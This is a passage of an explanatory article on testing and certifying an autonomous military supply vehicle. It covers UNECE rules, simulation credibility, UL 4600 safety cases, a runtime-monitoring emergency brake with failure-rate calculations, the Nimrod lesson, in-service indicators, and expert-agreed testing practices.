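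The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also adopt, has developed a similar method with more parts. It starts from a catalog of scenarios and combines simulation, track tests and road tests. It also includes an audit of how the manufacturer finds hazards and manages changes, and monitoring and reporting after sale. UNECE calls this a multi-pillar approach because evidence from one part is meant to make up for weaknesses in another.

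Manufacturers who rely on simulation must show that their tools are credible. Assessors consider what the tools can represent, how closely their results match physical data, whether the software and data are correct, whether the tools suit the purpose, and whether staff can use them properly. As with the Pentagon's accreditation, a tool is assessed for a stated use, so it might pass for emergency braking on dry roads and fail for recognizing pedestrians at dusk. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already include such an assessment.

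UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a regulation for automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to present a safety case as well as test results. The regulation could not yet bind manufacturers in October 2026, because a new UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after countries receive formal notice. UNECE's existing regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, covers only driving within a lane or changing lanes on motorway-type roads.

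### Restricting, monitoring and arguing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. Philip Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument about surprises that test driving misses, led the drafting. Developers must address each topic the standard lists or explain why they left it out, and they must get an independent assessment. The standard doesn't set fixed tests or a passing score. As under ISO 21448, developers have to justify the level of risk they accept.

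For the supply vehicle, a safety case might restrict the operational domain and add an emergency brake that monitors the camera system. The brake uses a laser scanner and stops the vehicle for any large object ahead, whether or not the camera recognizes it. This is a form of runtime monitoring, in which a simpler system checks a learned one during operation and can override it. If p is the chance per mission that the camera system would cause a collision, and m is the share of those collisions that the brake fails to prevent, then

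failure rate = p × m

If p is one in 2,000 and m is 20%, the failure rate is one in 10,000, the army's limit. To show that p is no higher, the army would need about 7,400 live missions in which the camera system never creates a danger that only the brake could avert. The brake would also have to handle all of 17 staged dangers to show that m is no higher. Each test has a confidence of 97.5%, so together they support the limit with at least 95% confidence. Without the brake, the army would need 29,956 missions. With it, the army would need about a quarter as many, which would take four months instead of sixteen.

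That saving depends on whether the 17 dangers resemble those the camera system would actually create. Virtual-real testing can help by supplying real failures for the track, but an adaptive search doesn't find failures in proportion to how often they occur. The brake and the camera may also fail together. Suppose the camera system would cause five collisions in 10,000 missions, four in clear air and one in dust. The brake misses 5% of the dangers in clear air but 80% of those in dust, because dust scatters the laser. The remaining failures are

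4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.80 = 1.0 per 10,000 missions

Four-fifths of the failures happen in dust, so seventeen successful stops in clear air would provide no evidence about those. If the army keeps the vehicle out of dust, the failure rate falls to about 0.2 per 10,000 missions, well within the limit.

Such a restriction works only for conditions that a person or the vehicle can recognize in time. A dispatcher can check for dust, and the vehicle can calculate the sun's position from the clock and its heading. But the camera system cannot enforce "no unfamiliar objects" as a limit on the operational domain, because it mistakes the villager's metal sheet for part of a wall.

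The brake does better here because it only has to detect that something solid is ahead, so it would stop for the sheet even though no designer had thought of it. A simple rule like this is the most promising way for a certificate to cover some unforeseen situations, because engineers can verify it over a wide range of objects without listing them. But it protects only against the dangers it covers, and the scanner might miss a ditch. Stopping is also not always safe for a military vehicle, since an enemy who knows about the brake could halt the convoy with a sheet of plywood.

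The next table sets out part of the resulting safety case. Its last column contains observations that would count against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays within its operational domain. | Tests of the dust sensor and the low-sun check | A log showing that it drove through thick dust |
| The camera system rarely creates a danger. | Live missions, after a search for failures and repairs | More emergency stops for real dangers than predicted |
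| The brake prevents at least 80% of the resulting collisions. | Verified software and staged dangers | Repeated near-misses in which it did not act |
| Updates do not make the vehicle more dangerous. | Comparison of both versions in simulation, then on the track | A collision that the earlier version would have avoided |

Critics object that people who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports the claim and may overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has made this objection and recommends looking instead for ways a system could be unsafe.

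The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to identify the danger properly. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm that belief.

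A developer of the supply vehicle could make the same mistake with simulated missions. If the vehicle passes a million of them, the developer may conclude that the simulator is good because the vehicle is known to be safe, and that the vehicle is safe because it passed in a good simulator, without independent evidence for either claim.

UL 4600 is meant to prevent this by attaching measurable indicators to the claims and tracking them after the vehicle enters service. Suppose the safety case assumes that the camera system overlooks a person in no more than one in 100,000 encounters. With 60 missions a day and 50 encounters per mission, the army should expect one such error about every 33 days. If the laser scanner reveals three such errors in one week, the assumption is probably wrong, because at the assumed rate that would happen by chance in about 0.1% of weeks. The army could then correct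 the safety case before anyone is hurt.

Indicators can also miss failures. The army counts only errors that the scanner or a reviewer notices, so when dust hides a person from both the camera and the scanner, the error is not counted. Independent assessors therefore have reason to ask which failures the indicators would miss, and regulators have reason to require reports of serious incidents instead of relying on the developer's summary.

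The Pentagon requires much of what goes into a safety case, though it does not always use that term. Testers must collect evidence and develop a rationale for a system's performance across its full range of operating conditions, including those they did not test directly. Programs need a plan for monitoring systems in service and for deciding when a change calls for new tests. Testers must also support features such as automatic shutdown and a return to an earlier version. If a model keeps training, they must state when and how often, including any training during a test.

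### Where American and Chinese experts agree

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes a list of 22 practices for testing military AI. Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed the list in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion. Participants in the wider dialogue included academics and former officials, and they did not negotiate for their governments.

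The experts agreed that test data should come from conditions as close as possible to actual use, ideally from the real world. Tests should cover real conditions, unusual cases, and the system's ability to fall back to a safe mode. Test plans should specify when and how far testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it, especially if an enemy is likely to deceive the system. These recommendations are close to the Pentagon's rules and compatible with the CICC sequence from simulation to physical trials, although that sequence lacks a comparable test of the simulator.

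They also agreed that testing should continue throughout a system's life. Operators should check again for hazards before moving a system to a new setting, or when its surroundings change significantly. Moving the supply vehicle from a desert road to a mountain pass, for example, would mean reassessing its safety even if no one had changed the software. Governments should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and should publish parts of their testing methods.

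The experts asked testers to pay special attention to the known weaknesses of large language models and to how developers adapt them. The Pentagon's manual leaves generative AI for a later revision.

They also recommended the precautionary principle until states have more experience, which means proceeding cautiously and pausing for review when a new system's effects are unknown or disputed. A tester could apply it by treating a lack of evidence about how the vehicle performs in dust as a reason to keep it out of dust. A commander might answer that delay also has risks, because soldiers would have to drive the supply trucks in the meantime.

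Agreement among experts may not carry over to procurement decisions, because the summary gives no failure limit, confidence level or minimum number of live trials. Two governments could follow all 22 practices and still disagree about whether 29 live missions and a million simulated ones are enough to allow the supply vehicle on a road with civilians.
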